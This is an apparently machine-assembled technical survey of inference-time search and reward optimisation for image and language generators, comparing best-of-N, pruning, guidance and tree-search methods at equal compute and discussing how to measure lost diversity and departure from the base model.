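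What to count also depends on who is comparing the methods. Someone who downloads a tuned model doesn't have to train it and should compare only the compute used per image, while the group that trained it should also count the 336 hours of training.

### The cost of finding good settings

The 336 GPU-hours cover one training run at one strength of the KL penalty. Finding a good strength can take several runs. Manujith and colleagues trained SDXL at six strengths for their main tests, which took about 2,000 GPU-hours in total. If a method needs all six runs to find a good strength, its break-even point is six times as high.

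Their own method avoids such a sweep by imitating other strengths while generating images. They write that its extra network passes always use less compute than a full sweep. That is true if the method is used only to choose a setting, but not if it keeps generating images indefinitely. Skipping two of three training runs saves 672 GPU-hours, and the second network would use that much after a few hundred thousand images. They also suggest using the method to find a promising range and then training only there, which avoids the problem.

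Tuning search methods also takes compute. To look for better PSP schedules on Stable Diffusion 3.5, Guimarães and Perona first recorded rewards at every step for 100 prompts. This took 39 H200-hours, enough to generate about 3,700 images with PSP. They could then test schedules in 40 minutes without a GPU. The tuned schedules brought little or no improvement, and the main comparison uses the untuned one, so the tuning compute doesn't need to be counted in PSP's main results. Rawal and colleagues' draft settings, however, come from a 200-iteration search on 120 prompts, which the 300-second limit doesn't include.

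### Why equal iterations can cost different amounts

Training iterations, like the optimisation steps in Jajal and colleagues' plots, can include very different amounts of work. For example, GRPO with 8 images per prompt and 20 denoising steps per image, the setting in Rawal and colleagues' training experiment, takes 160 steps to generate the images for each prompt. If the update runs forwards and backwards through every step, it uses about as much compute as another 480 steps, for a total of 640.

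Now suppose a rival method generates 16 full images and trains on the 8 most informative. Its update takes the same compute, but generation doubles to 320 steps and the total rises to 800. At equal iterations, the rival method uses 25% more compute and twice as many reward calls. Comparing by iterations also favors methods that train on images generated in advance, because their iteration count leaves out generation altogether.

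Rawal and colleagues matched compute well when they tested a version of Flow-GRPO that chooses 8 images from 16. They made the 16 images as quick drafts and adjusted the settings until drafting, scoring and selecting together took no longer than generating 8 images normally. The updates also take the same time, so an iteration takes about as long in both versions.

### One output or several

A budget of 16 images can produce at least three different averages. In the normal model from earlier, the best of 16 scores 1.77 standard deviations above the base model's average. The top four of 16 average 1.20, and splitting the images into four groups and taking the best of each gives 1.03. All three use the same compute, but the highest applies to a user who wants one image and the other two apply to a user who wants four.

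Guimarães and Perona grade one image per prompt, while Rawal and colleagues average the grades of the four images their reward model ranks highest. "Best-of-N" therefore means different things in the two papers, and their scores would not be comparable even if both used the same generator and compute budget.

PSP can try extra seeds only if the user wants few images relative to the budget. Its default schedule finishes only two images. If a user wants four, four complete runs use the whole budget of 256 steps, leaving none for extra seeds. Doubling the budget to 512 steps makes room for pruning again, for example from 16 seeds to 8 to 4. Each method should therefore be compared with a baseline that returns the same number of images.

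### Which unit suits whom

For research, the most useful record lists the number of generator evaluations and the number of outputs scored separately, with the time each takes. Another group can then recalculate the total, as they can from LiDAR's breakdown of its time in seconds. FLOPs are worth adding when the generators differ in size.

A company that serves images cares about how long each user waits and how many GPU-seconds each returned image takes, including that image's share of training. These two goals can favour different methods. On eight GPUs, best-of-8 runs every seed to the end and takes little longer than generating a single image. PSP can't finish any sooner, but it frees four GPUs after a quarter of the steps and two more at the halfway point, so the company can serve more users with the same machines.

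Someone with one small GPU has to consider peak memory first. With the settings Guimarães and Perona used, best-of-8 on SDXL would fit on a 12 GB card, but PSP would not. A fair comparison for that user would measure how long each method takes at the largest batch size that fits. PSP would need smaller batches and take longer, so it may lose part of its speed advantage over best-of-8.

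## Which methods beat best-of-N at equal compute?

Few methods have clearly beaten best-of-N at equal compute when graded by a judge other than the optimised reward. With a budget of about four images per prompt, most search methods that reached a higher reward than best-of-N were no better at matching the prompt, and some were worse. The main exceptions are close variants of best-of-N that look for candidates that are better or take less compute to generate. Tree search may do better with far larger budgets, but the evidence for that is mostly scores on the optimised reward.

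### Eight samplers with the same budget

Guimarães and Perona ran the broadest of these tests. They compared PSP, their pruning method, with best-of-4 and six earlier methods. Every method used ImageReward and took as many denoising steps as four ordinary images, a count that leaves out extra decoding and scoring. The earlier methods were:

- **FK-Steering**, a form of SMC.
- **BFS** (breadth-first search), which in this test was FK-Steering with less random resampling and gentler selection early on.
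- **SVDD**, which tries several continuations of a partial image and favours those with a high predicted reward.
- **DSearch**, a tree search that follows fewer partial images as it goes but tries more continuations of each.
- **NTS** (noise trajectory search), which searches over the noise added at each step.
- **RBF** (rollover budget forcing), which saves computation early and spends it on later steps.

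The table gives ImageReward (IR) and GenEval scores, averaged over three runs on GenEval's 553 prompts.

| Method | SD 1.5, IR | SD 1.5, GenEval | SDXL, IR | SDXL, GenEval | SD 3.5 Large, IR | SD 3.5 Large, GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image | −0.159 | 0.434 | 0.431 | 0.529 | 1.045 | 0.713 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.655 | 0.542 | 1.098 | 0.629 | 1.336 | 0.747 |
| FK-Steering | 0.640 | 0.531 | 1.189 | 0.627 | 1.294 | 0.742 |
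| BFS | 0.820 | 0.564 | 1.247 | 0.636 | 1.343 | 0.747 |
| SVDD | 0.731 | 0.489 | 0.682 | 0.556 | 1.113 | 0.719 |
| DSearch | 0.783 | 0.506 | 1.186 | 0.589 | 1.144 | 0.704 |
| NTS | 0.485 | 0.478 | 0.967 | 0.580 | 1.086 | 0.699 |
| RBF | 0.670 | 0.520 | 1.133 | 0.618 | 1.253 | 0.738 |
| PSP | 0.827 | 0.574 | 1.224 | 0.645 | 1.380 | 0.747 |

Five of the six earlier methods scored below best-of-4 on GenEval with all three generators. The sixth, BFS, beat it with two generators and tied with the third. Of the five, FK-Steering was roughly level with best-of-4, trailing by only 0.2 to 1.1 percentage points, which could easily be chance. DSearch trailed by about four points with each generator.

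Guimarães and Perona also had 249 people check whether images from five of the samplers matched their prompts. Three people judged each image, and the majority answer counted.

| Method | SD 1.5 | SDXL | SD 3.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 43.1% | 53.1% | 78.7% |
| Best-of-4 | 59.4% | 68.2% | 83.1% |
| FK-Steering | 56.9% | 67.6% | 83.7% |
| DSearch | 51.4% | 64.9% | 82.4% |
| PSP | 62.4% | 71.3% | 84.1% |

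The single-image scores for SDXL and SD 3.5 Large are within four points of those Kamath and colleagues collected with the same questions, which is some reassurance that the raters are reliable. Most of the improvement came from best-of-4, which added 16, 15 and 4 points to the single-image scores. PSP added another 3, 3 and 1 points, each small compared with its margin of error.

### When a higher reward didn't help

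Six earlier methods on three generators give 18 comparisons with best-of-4. In nine of them, the earlier method scored lower than best-of-4 on both ImageReward, the reward being optimised, and GenEval. Five of the nine cases were on SD 3.5, where the sampler is a likely cause. Resampling and branching need noise to make copies of a partial image diverge, but too much noise damages this generator's images. For most of the methods, Guimarães and Perona used the largest amount of noise that did not lower ImageReward. This was very little, so the copies probably stayed almost identical.

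In the other nine comparisons, the earlier method had a higher ImageReward than best-of-N, but its GenEval score was lower in six, tied in one and higher in two, both for BFS. The clearest case is DSearch on SD 1.5, which beat best-of-4 on the optimised reward (0.783 to 0.655) but lost on GenEval (0.506 to 0.542) and in human evaluation (51.4% to 59.4%).

Guimarães and Perona attribute this to reward hacking. Best-of-N and PSP only choose between starting seeds, while the other methods intervene during generation to raise the reward. This fits the earlier argument that methods differ in how much of their reward gain is error. But the samplers also differed, since best-of-4 and PSP ran without added noise and the other methods ran with it. Without a best-of-4 run on the noisy sampler, the two explanations can't be separated.

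The same thing happened when HPSv2 was the optimised reward. On both SD 1.5 and SDXL, DSearch had the highest HPSv2 score of the four methods tested, ahead of PSP, but the lowest GenEval score.

GenEval may also favor best-of-N and PSP. The early steps of generation largely determine what GenEval checks, so a good seed matters a lot, and fine detail comes later. When ImageReward guided the search on SDXL, DSearch, NTS and RBF scored 0.298 to 0.302 on HPSv2, which also reflects how attractive an image is, compared with 0.294 for PSP and 0.290 for best-of-4. Guimarães and Perona acknowledge that PSP's advantage shrinks when late detail matters most.

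They ran this test themselves, and their method won. They had to adapt the other methods to the budget, and DSearch ran with a beam and tree width of only two. SVDD beat best-of-4 on ImageReward with SD 1.5 but fell far behind with SDXL. They ran a different version of SVDD with SDXL, so that result may be weak evidence about the original method. They compared all eight samplers at only one budget and tested only PSP and best-of-N at other budgets, up to 16 images.

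### Why early pruning works

PSP nearly matches best-of-8 with little more compute than best-of-4. The first cut, from eight seeds to four, keeps the seed that would have produced the highest-scoring image about 80% of the time. The next cut keeps the best of the remaining four about 90% of the time. When a cut drops the best seed, another one is usually nearly as good, so on SDXL and SD 3.5 each cut lowers the final reward by only about 0.01 on average.

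If image scores are normally distributed, the best of eight averages 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.03 for the best of four. This gain is useful, but in practice it shrinks as the generator improves. PSP's lead over best-of-4 on GenEval fell from 3.2 points with SD 1.5 to 1.6 with SDXL and zero with SD 3.5.

Best-of-N's score also depends on whether it varies the seed or the prompt. When Guimarães and Perona fixed the seed and chose among four rewrites of the prompt, the method scored 0.512 on GenEval with SD 1.5 and 0.598 with SDXL. Choosing among four seeds with one prompt scored higher, at 0.542 and 0.629.

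Selection also adds to the benefit of training. Best-of-4 from DPO-tuned SDXL scored 0.657, compared with 0.629 from the untuned model, and PSP on the tuned model scored 0.667. A single image from the tuned model scored 0.581, but it took a quarter of the denoising steps.

### Steering the other candidates towards the best one

Kim and colleagues report that their method, Best-of-N Guidance (BoNG), came first in 29 of 36 comparisons with best-of-N and SMC. BoNG generates N images together. At two to four steps near the middle, it predicts each finished image, finds the prediction with the highest reward, and pushes the other partial images towards it. If $\hat x_i$ is the prediction for image $i$ and $\hat x_{\text{best}}$ is the highest-scoring one, the push is

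$$\frac{s}{\sigma_t^2}\,(\hat x_{\text{best}} - \hat x_i)$$

where $s$ sets the strength and $\sigma_t$ is the current noise level. The leading image gets no push. After these steps, generation continues normally, and BoNG returns the finished image with the highest reward.

The 36 comparisons cover two generators, two samplers, three values of N and three scores:

| Score | Role | BoNG first or tied for first |
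|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | Optimised reward | 11 of 12 |
| CLIP | Other judge | 12 of 12, including three ties |
| GenEval | Other judge | 6 of 12 |

The headline result therefore depends partly on which reward was optimised. Against best-of-N alone, BoNG scored higher on GenEval in all six comparisons with SD 1.5 but in only two of six with SDXL. The comparisons at N = 2 also have only one distinct baseline, because SMC's scores are identical to best-of-N's, probably because the SMC code never resampled with just two particles.

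BoNG needs no extra network evaluations, but decoding and scoring the predictions takes time. With SD 1.5 and 100 steps, BoNG took 8.06 seconds to generate four images, compared with 7.07 for ordinary sampling. Best-of-N could draw about 4.6 images in 8.06 seconds. In the normal model, this would raise its ImageReward from 0.742 to about 0.80, closing about a third of the gap to BoNG's 0.894.

Changing the reward matters more. With HPSv2 as the optimised reward, BoNG's chosen image scored 0.288 on HPSv2 and 0.514 on GenEval, against 0.287 and 0.517 for best-of-4. With HPSv3, BoNG again scored slightly higher than best-of-4 on the reward and slightly lower on GenEval. These tests used only SD 1.5, but they suggest that BoNG's advantage for a single image depends on using ImageReward as the reward. PSP kept a small GenEval lead over best-of-4 on all three generators when HPSv2 was the reward.

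BoNG's gain also depends on when guidance starts. In a single run of best-of-4 and four versions of BoNG, best-of-4 scored 0.532 on GenEval, and BoNG with guidance from step 40 to step 44 scored 0.559. The versions that started guidance at step 20, 60 or 80 scored between 0.523 and 0.528, slightly below best-of-4. Early predictions are unreliable, and the layout has mostly settled by the later steps.

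Kim and colleagues reran a table of results that they had first quoted from the LiDAR paper. The table averages the scores of four images per prompt instead of taking the best one. The quoted methods ranked in the same order in the rerun, which also added SMC, a method the main table leaves out. SMC averaged 0.641 on ImageReward and 0.517 on GenEval, compared with 0.506 and 0.511 for BoNG, in almost the same time. Kim and colleagues argue that SMC doesn't suit a user who wants four different images, because resampling makes copies. SMC's images were more alike, which is a good reason to prefer BoNG for some uses.

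The same paper has some evidence for LiDAR. When LiDAR generated nine rough images, then four full ones, and returned the best, it scored 0.866 on ImageReward and 0.549 on GenEval in 8.24 seconds. Best-of-4 scored 0.742 and 0.525 in slightly less time. But LiDAR with 50 rough images and two full ones took 10.59 seconds and scored no better than best-of-4, so whether LiDAR wins can depend on how it divides its budget between rough and full images.

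### Tree search with much larger budgets

*Diffusion Tree Sampling* reports matching best-of-N with up to five times less compute. Its search method, DTS\*, stores every partial image it generates in a tree. It repeatedly follows the most promising branch, adds a new continuation, finishes that image and scores it. It then uses the score to update the estimated value of every earlier point on the branch, which guides later attempts. Because these estimates come from finished images, the method avoids relying on poor early guesses. A new attempt can also start partway through an old one and skip the steps they share.

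The main image test used SD 1.5 and 200 prompts, and tracked the highest ImageReward found as the number of network evaluations increased. DTS\* reached a given reward with less computation than best-of-N or FK-Steering. This is good evidence that DTS\* is a better optimiser, but the main image results were scored only by the reward being optimised, so they can't show whether the images improved as much as the reward did.

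A second test, with the aesthetic score as the reward and animal names as prompts, shows how ranking methods by reward alone can mislead. FK-Steering reached the highest scores at every budget, but its images were visibly over-optimised. The images from DTS\* scored lower but matched the prompts better.

Differences in judges, rewards and budgets explain much of the apparent disagreement between these papers:

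| | PSP | BoNG | DTS\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical budget per prompt | 128 or 256 denoising steps | 100 to 400 denoising steps | Up to about 100,000 network evaluations |
| Optimised rewards | ImageReward, HPSv2 | ImageReward, with smaller tests of HPSv2 and HPSv3 | ImageReward, aesthetic score |
| Other judges | GenEval, HPSv2, people | GenEval, CLIP | None in the main image results |
| ImageReward against best-of-N | Higher on all three generators | Higher in all 12 main comparisons | Same reward with up to five times less compute |
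| GenEval against best-of-N | Higher on two generators, tied on one | Higher in 8 of 12 main comparisons | Not in the main results |

All three methods beat best-of-N on ImageReward, but their advantage is less certain under other judges and with stronger generators. The budget of 100,000 evaluations is hundreds of times larger than the other budgets. At that size, best-of-N improves very slowly because each doubling of N adds less than the last, while a tree search has enough evaluations to identify which branches are worth exploring. DTS\* could therefore be the best of these methods for a very large search but a poor choice when the budget is four images.

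The paper also tested text generation, using a diffusion language model and a reward for grammatical sentences. DTS\* again reached the highest reward, and its texts were more varied than FK-Steering's. The test covered only 15 prompts, and the reward was again the main measure of quality.

### When is best-of-N the best possible choice?

Best-of-N has only one setting, N. A larger N makes a good candidate more likely, but it also makes selecting an answer that the reward model overrates more likely. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that this can make best-of-N worse than other ways of choosing from the same candidates.

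Let $\varepsilon$ be the typical error of the reward model on the base model's outputs, measured as a root mean square. Let $\pi^*$ be a target distribution with high average quality and $p$ the base model's distribution. The coverage

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{p(y)}\right]$$

is small if the base model already produces the target's answers fairly often. For quality between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the target's average quality by at most

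$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

More samples reduce the first term and increase the second. The shortfall is smallest at $N \approx (C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$, where it is about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$. Huang and colleagues give another selection rule with a shortfall of about $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, and prove that no rule can guarantee a better rate. With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, best-of-N has its smallest shortfall, about 0.10, at about 100 samples, while the other rule has a shortfall of about 0.03.

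The rule accepts an answer with a probability that rises in proportion to how far its reward exceeds a cutoff. This limits how much more likely an overrated answer can become. A separate setting controls how strongly the rule selects for reward, so drawing more samples does not keep increasing the risk of overoptimisation.

The gap disappears when quality is pass or fail. If a share $a$ of the base model's answers are correct and the target is the base model restricted to those answers, every correct answer becomes $1/a$ times as likely, so no rare, exceptional answer needs a much larger boost. Best-of-N with a well-chosen N then achieves the best possible rate. GenEval's verdicts are also pass or fail, which may help explain why best-of-4 was hard to beat there.

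The experiments show that best-of-N can lower accuracy when N is large, but they give weaker evidence that the new rule is better. Huang and colleagues compared the rule with best-of-8,192 on three sets of questions, using four reward models and Phi-3-Mini as the generator. On school mathematics with the smallest reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% from the base model's level, while the new rule raised it by 0.9%. The new rule had the higher average in 8 of the 12 comparisons, but that comparison was the only one where the reported error ranges didn't overlap. Huang and colleagues also tuned the strength of their rule but kept N fixed, so a smaller N might have closed much of the gap.

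Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use different measures and reach a conclusion more favourable to best-of-N. They replace average quality with the win rate, the chance that the chosen answer is better than a random one from the base model, and measure the reward model's error by how often it puts two random answers in the wrong order. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

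The change of measure matters because a win counts the same whether the answer is slightly or vastly better. Missing a rare, extremely good answer can therefore lower best-of-N's average quality a lot but barely changes its win rate. Both results are correct, and which one applies depends on whether the size of an improvement matters to the user.

Neither result shows that a large N is safe. Best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely, so a reward model that misorders 1% of random pairs can misjudge up to 16% of comparisons involving a best-of-16 answer. Published image reward models disagree with people about 30% of the time. At that error rate, the same calculation exceeds 100% at N = 4 and so gives no guarantee.

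As a remedy, Sriraman and Block propose drawing any number of answers and returning a random one from the top-scoring fraction. A fraction of one sixteenth keeps selection about as strong as in best-of-16. With 1,600 answers, that means picking one of the top 100. Drawing more answers then makes the cutoff more precise without pushing the choice toward more extreme scores. The fraction still needs tuning, and they expect best-of-N to remain the dominant method wherever performance doesn't have to hold up as N grows.

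Both papers cover only rules that draw complete answers and choose among them. Their limits therefore don't apply to PSP, which saves computation by abandoning images early, or to BoNG and DTS\*, which change how the generator produces its candidates.

### In language-model training, equal tokens reversed a ranking

In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra scoring is also worth the compute during training. They used mathematics problems, with standard GRPO as the simple baseline instead of best-of-N. Standard GRPO rewards a solution only for its final answer, so every token gets the same credit. A dense reward is meant to give more credit to the steps that helped.

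The main dense reward is computed by cutting each solution at five points and generating four continuations from each cut. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates how likely the solution was to succeed from that point, and a step earns credit if it raises that share. These continuations made up 91% of the tokens generated. The same budget of 12.25 million tokens allowed 584 training updates with standard GRPO and 50 with the dense reward.

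The table shows how many percentage points the dense reward gained or lost in accuracy compared with standard GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Basis of comparison | Four continuations per cut | Two | One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal updates | +1.5 | | |
| Equal tokens | −14.9 | −11.2 | −6.8 |
| Equal training time | −7.8 | −5.1 | −2.2 |

The dense reward improved each update, but not by enough to make up for the extra tokens it required. Counting tokens exaggerates the difference in training time, because the model can generate continuations quickly in large batches and never has to train on them. Even so, standard GRPO won in all 12 seeds at equal training time. The dense reward also lost to standard GRPO at equal tokens on three Qwen3 models, by 8 to 10 points.

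This evidence is unusually careful because Singh and colleagues fixed the main comparisons before running them and were not promoting a dense reward of their own. But the models were small, and the compute budget allowed only about 50 updates with the most compute-intensive reward. In much longer training, standard GRPO might level off and a dense reward might catch up.

They found a smaller gain from choosing the training problems more carefully. GRPO learns nothing from problems whose solutions are all right or all wrong, so they used a predictor to pick problems that the model should solve about half the time. Checking 24 candidate problems took one forward pass and generated no tokens. At equal tokens, Qwen3-0.6B gained 1.7 points and Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 0.8, and both gains held up on new seeds and unseen problems. At equal training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. Standard GRPO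 with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of the same accuracy.

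## How should lost diversity and departure from the original model be measured?

Scoring outputs one at a time does not detect lost variety, so researchers also need to measure how varied the outputs are and how far they have moved from the base model's. For methods that aim at the tilted distribution, even the reward can be too high.

### When a higher reward is further from the target

Let $\pi$ be the distribution of a method's outputs, $p$ the base model and $p_\lambda$ the tilted distribution. The method's distance from its target is

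$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_\lambda) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] + \log Z$$

The last term is the same for every method, so a comparison needs only the average reward and the KL divergence from the base model. Suppose method A has an average reward of 2.0 and is 5 nats from the base model, while method B has an average reward of 1.5 and is 1 nat away. B is closer to the target by 3.5 nats at $\lambda = 1$, the two tie at $\lambda = 8$, and A is closer by 1 nat at $\lambda = 10$.

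*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this relation to explain why a large $\lambda$ leads to mode collapse, in which a model produces only a few kinds of output. If the model can't represent the target exactly, even a small advantage in reward eventually outweighs any loss of variety.

### Why guidance overshoots

In *Are we really tilting?*, Dandapanthula and Boffi show that common guidance methods miss the tilted distribution even in very simple cases. Exact guidance needs to know, for each partial image $x$ at time $t$, the average exponentiated reward of the finished images it could become:

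$$h_t(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda r(X_1)} \,\big|\, X_t = x\big]$$

This is called the Doob h-function. Guidance pushes the partial image in the direction that increases $\log h_t$ fastest. The exact average cannot be computed for real generators, so methods average over $k$ sampled endings, usually with a small $k$. With one ending, the logarithm cancels the exponential, and the push follows the slope of the reward. That push is too strong while the ending is still uncertain.

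The paper's formulas give exact numbers for a small example. Let the base model's outputs be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, let the reward be $-(x-2)^2$, and let $\lambda = 1$.

| | Mean | Variance | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0 | 1 | −5.00 |
| Exact tilted distribution | 1.33 | 0.33 | −0.78 |
| Guidance with one sample | 2.15 | 0.14 | −0.16 |

One-sample guidance overshoots even the reward's peak at 2, and its outputs vary too little. It also has a higher average reward than the exact answer, so it would come first in a ranking by reward. More samples help slowly, because the result with $k$ samples can differ from the one-sample result by at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log k}$. Doubling the limit for 8 samples therefore takes 4,096 samples.

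Dandapanthula and Boffi propose weakening the push early on, by replacing $\lambda$ with a smaller $\lambda_t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_t} = \frac{1}{\lambda} + 2v_t, \qquad \frac{1}{v_t} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2} + \Big(\frac{t}{1-t}\Big)^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the base model's outputs, and $v_t$ is the variance that remains among the possible endings. In the example, $\lambda_t$ starts at 1/3, reaches 1/2 halfway through and ends at 1. This damping takes no extra computation. It is exact only for a quadratic reward and normal outputs with the same variance in every direction, so for real generators $\sigma$ must be tuned. In a FLUX.1 test that rewarded blue pixels, ordinary guidance washed out a fox's orange fur, while damped guidance kept it. Most of the FLUX.1 evidence is example images like this one.

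Guidance also chooses poorly between modes (separate clusters of similar outputs), and damping doesn't fix this. The sampled endings usually stay in the cluster that the partial image is already heading for, so a better cluster elsewhere has no influence. Suppose two clusters are equally likely, and the reward is 0 throughout one and −1 throughout the other. The reward has no slope within either cluster, so guidance leaves the split at 50%. At $\lambda = 1$, the exact target puts 73% of outputs in the better cluster. Selection can make up for what guidance misses, since best-of-2 puts 75% there, but best-of-4 overshoots the target at 94%.

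Both failures appear in a test on a two-dimensional checkerboard. The base model draws points evenly from the board's squares, and the reward is highest around one location. Spread is the sum of the variances along the two axes. The best-of-N rows are for samples chosen from among guided samples.

| Method | Average reward | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tilted distribution | 0.914 | 0.457 |
| Guidance, 1 sample | 0.764 | 1.930 |
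| Guidance, 8 samples | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| Best-of-4 with damping | 0.920 | 0.429 |

Best-of-4 has the highest reward but less than a quarter of the target's spread. Best-of-2, which uses half as many samples, and best-of-4 with damping both come much closer to the target. Guidance alone has too much spread because many of its points remain in low-reward squares. A single figure for spread could therefore match the target by luck, if too little variety within clusters offset too many clusters.

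### What the common measures capture

Real generators have no exact target to compare with, so researchers use indirect measures. The first five measures in this table compare a method's outputs with the base model's, and the rest use only the method's own outputs.

| Measure | What it calculates | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| FID | Distance between the means and covariances of two image sets, using features from the Inception image classifier | Whether the images lost variety or changed style |
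| CMMD | Distance between two image sets in CLIP's features, without assuming that they are normally distributed | The same, and anything CLIP doesn't represent |
| Precision | Share of the method's images that lie close to base-model images | Lost variety |
| Recall | Share of base-model images that lie close to the method's images | Whether the lost images were worth keeping |
| KL divergence | How much more likely the method's outputs are under the method than under the base model, on a log scale | Outputs that the method has stopped producing |
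| Pairwise LPIPS | Average visual difference between two images for the same prompt | Quality, since bad images can add variety |
| Vendi score | Effective number of different outputs | Quality, and differences that its similarity measure ignores |
| Distinct n-grams | Share of word sequences that aren't repeats | Different wordings of the same idea |
| pass@k | Chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct | Variety among the correct answers |

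FID is the most common of these for images. With means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$, it is

$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

With a single feature, FID reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose the base model has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One method shifts the mean to 0.5 and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, while another keeps the mean and halves the standard deviation. Both have an FID of 0.25, although only the second has lost variety. *CADMA* (2026) also criticizes FID and CMMD for not separating fidelity from diversity.

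FID also has technical faults. *TRIG* (2026) cites evidence that resizing and compression change the score, and that the estimate's bias depends on the model being tested. According to *M3-Score* (2026), some distortions improve FID, while CMMD behaves more consistently and needs fewer images.

CMMD is less independent when the optimised reward also uses CLIP, as PickScore and HPSv2 do, because training on such a reward may change the features that CMMD measures. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) raises a similar concern about a generator built on DINOv2 features, and treats CMMD as the more independent measure in that case.

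Comparing generated images with photographs mainly tests realism. To measure departure from the base model, *FullFlow* (2026) instead uses reference images from that model, generated with the same prompts, seed and sampler settings. A large distance is not necessarily a fault, since the change may be intended. For example, *Diversify Diffusion with Temperature Sampling and Variance-Corrective Time Shifting* (2026) deliberately moves away from the training distribution to increase variety, which worsens its CMMD score.

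KL divergence is easy to estimate for language models, but for diffusion models usually only an upper bound can be computed. KL divergence also penalises lost outputs only weakly. If a model never produces outputs that made up 90% of the base model's probability, and keeps the relative probabilities of the others unchanged, its KL divergence from the base model is only $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ nats. For comparison, best-of-16 sampling can have a KL divergence of up to 1.8 nats.

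The Vendi score needs no reference set. It is the exponential of the entropy of a similarity matrix's eigenvalues, scaled to sum to one. Four identical images score 1, two unrelated pairs of identical images score 2, and four unrelated images score 4. The maximum is the number of outputs, so scores are comparable only between sets of the same size.

### Varied words and similar stories

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, show that measures of text diversity can move in opposite directions. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open language model. On a story-writing task, the final reasoning model's stories were more varied in wording than the pretrained model's but more alike in meaning. The measure of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average difference in meaning between stories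 fell from 0.54 to 0.20 and the Vendi score fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. A language-model judge still preferred the final model's stories more than 97% of the time.

Most of the reasoning model's loss of diversity came before reward training. Averaged over 15 tasks, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the pretrained model's diversity in meaning, DPO removed another 4 points, and reinforcement learning restored 4. In a second model trained on different data, the same three stages removed 38, 23 and 5 points. To isolate the effect of the reward, the comparison should start from the model just before reward training rather than the pretrained model.

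Some of the lost diversity was also undesirable because it came from wrong outputs. On school mathematics, the pretrained model was right 56% of the time and the reasoning model 93%, but every model's pass@16 was between 94% and 97%. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct outputs, 83% of the fall in diversity remained on an instruction-following test but only 38% on a programming test, and the rest came from removing wrong outputs.

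Pass@k can reveal a loss of diversity that average accuracy misses. Suppose one model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, while another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. Both have an average accuracy of 50%, but pass@16 is nearly 100% for the first model and 50% for the second. The loss can also spread to questions the model has not yet solved, where trying something new would be most useful. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that reinforcement learning reduced the number of different answers even on these questions.

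### One prompt or many

Diversity within a prompt is the variety among outputs for the same prompt, while diversity across prompts is the variety among all the model's outputs. In a hypothetical example, a generator makes two portraits for each of four prompts, and only the background varies.

| | Doctor | Teacher | Chef | Farmer | Backgrounds per prompt | Backgrounds overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
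| Base model | Park, office | Office, beach | Beach, street | Street, park | 2 | 4 |
| Method A | Park, park | Office, office | Beach, beach | Street, street | 1 | 4 |
| Method B | Park, office | Park, office | Park, office | Park, office | 2 | 2 |

Method A loses variety within each prompt but keeps the base model's full set of backgrounds, so FID or recall calculated on all the images together would not show this loss. Method B keeps two backgrounds per prompt, so pairwise LPIPS might not change, even though half of the backgrounds have disappeared overall. Studies should report diversity both within each prompt and across all prompts.

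### How much variety reward optimisation removes

In principle, unrestricted reward maximisation removes all diversity. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024), in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, prove that the optimal solution puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. This happens even if the reward has no errors. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that even with a perfect reward, we wouldn't want a language model that can produce only the best text.

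Jena and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL on PickScore or HPSv2 and tested three ways of preserving diversity: adding a KL penalty, scaling down the change in the weights, and their own method, which lets the base model control the early steps and the tuned model the later ones. They generated 50 images for each of 40 prompts and varied the strength of each method to plot reward against diversity. Their method had the best trade-off, though its lead was smaller with HPSv2. The ranking of the other two depended on the reward.

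They also proposed a spectral distance that compares only how widely the features vary and ignores any shift in their average. In the one-feature FID example, this distance is zero for the method that shifts the mean and 0.56 for the one that halves the standard deviation. It is a useful addition to FID, but it would miss a harmful shift that kept the variety the same.

In Jena and colleagues' user study, 36 people saw nine images from each model side by side, which lets people notice repeated faces or poses, and cast more than 1,500 votes. They found the images from the researchers' method more diverse and of higher quality, but the study compared it only with a model tuned without any protection for diversity.

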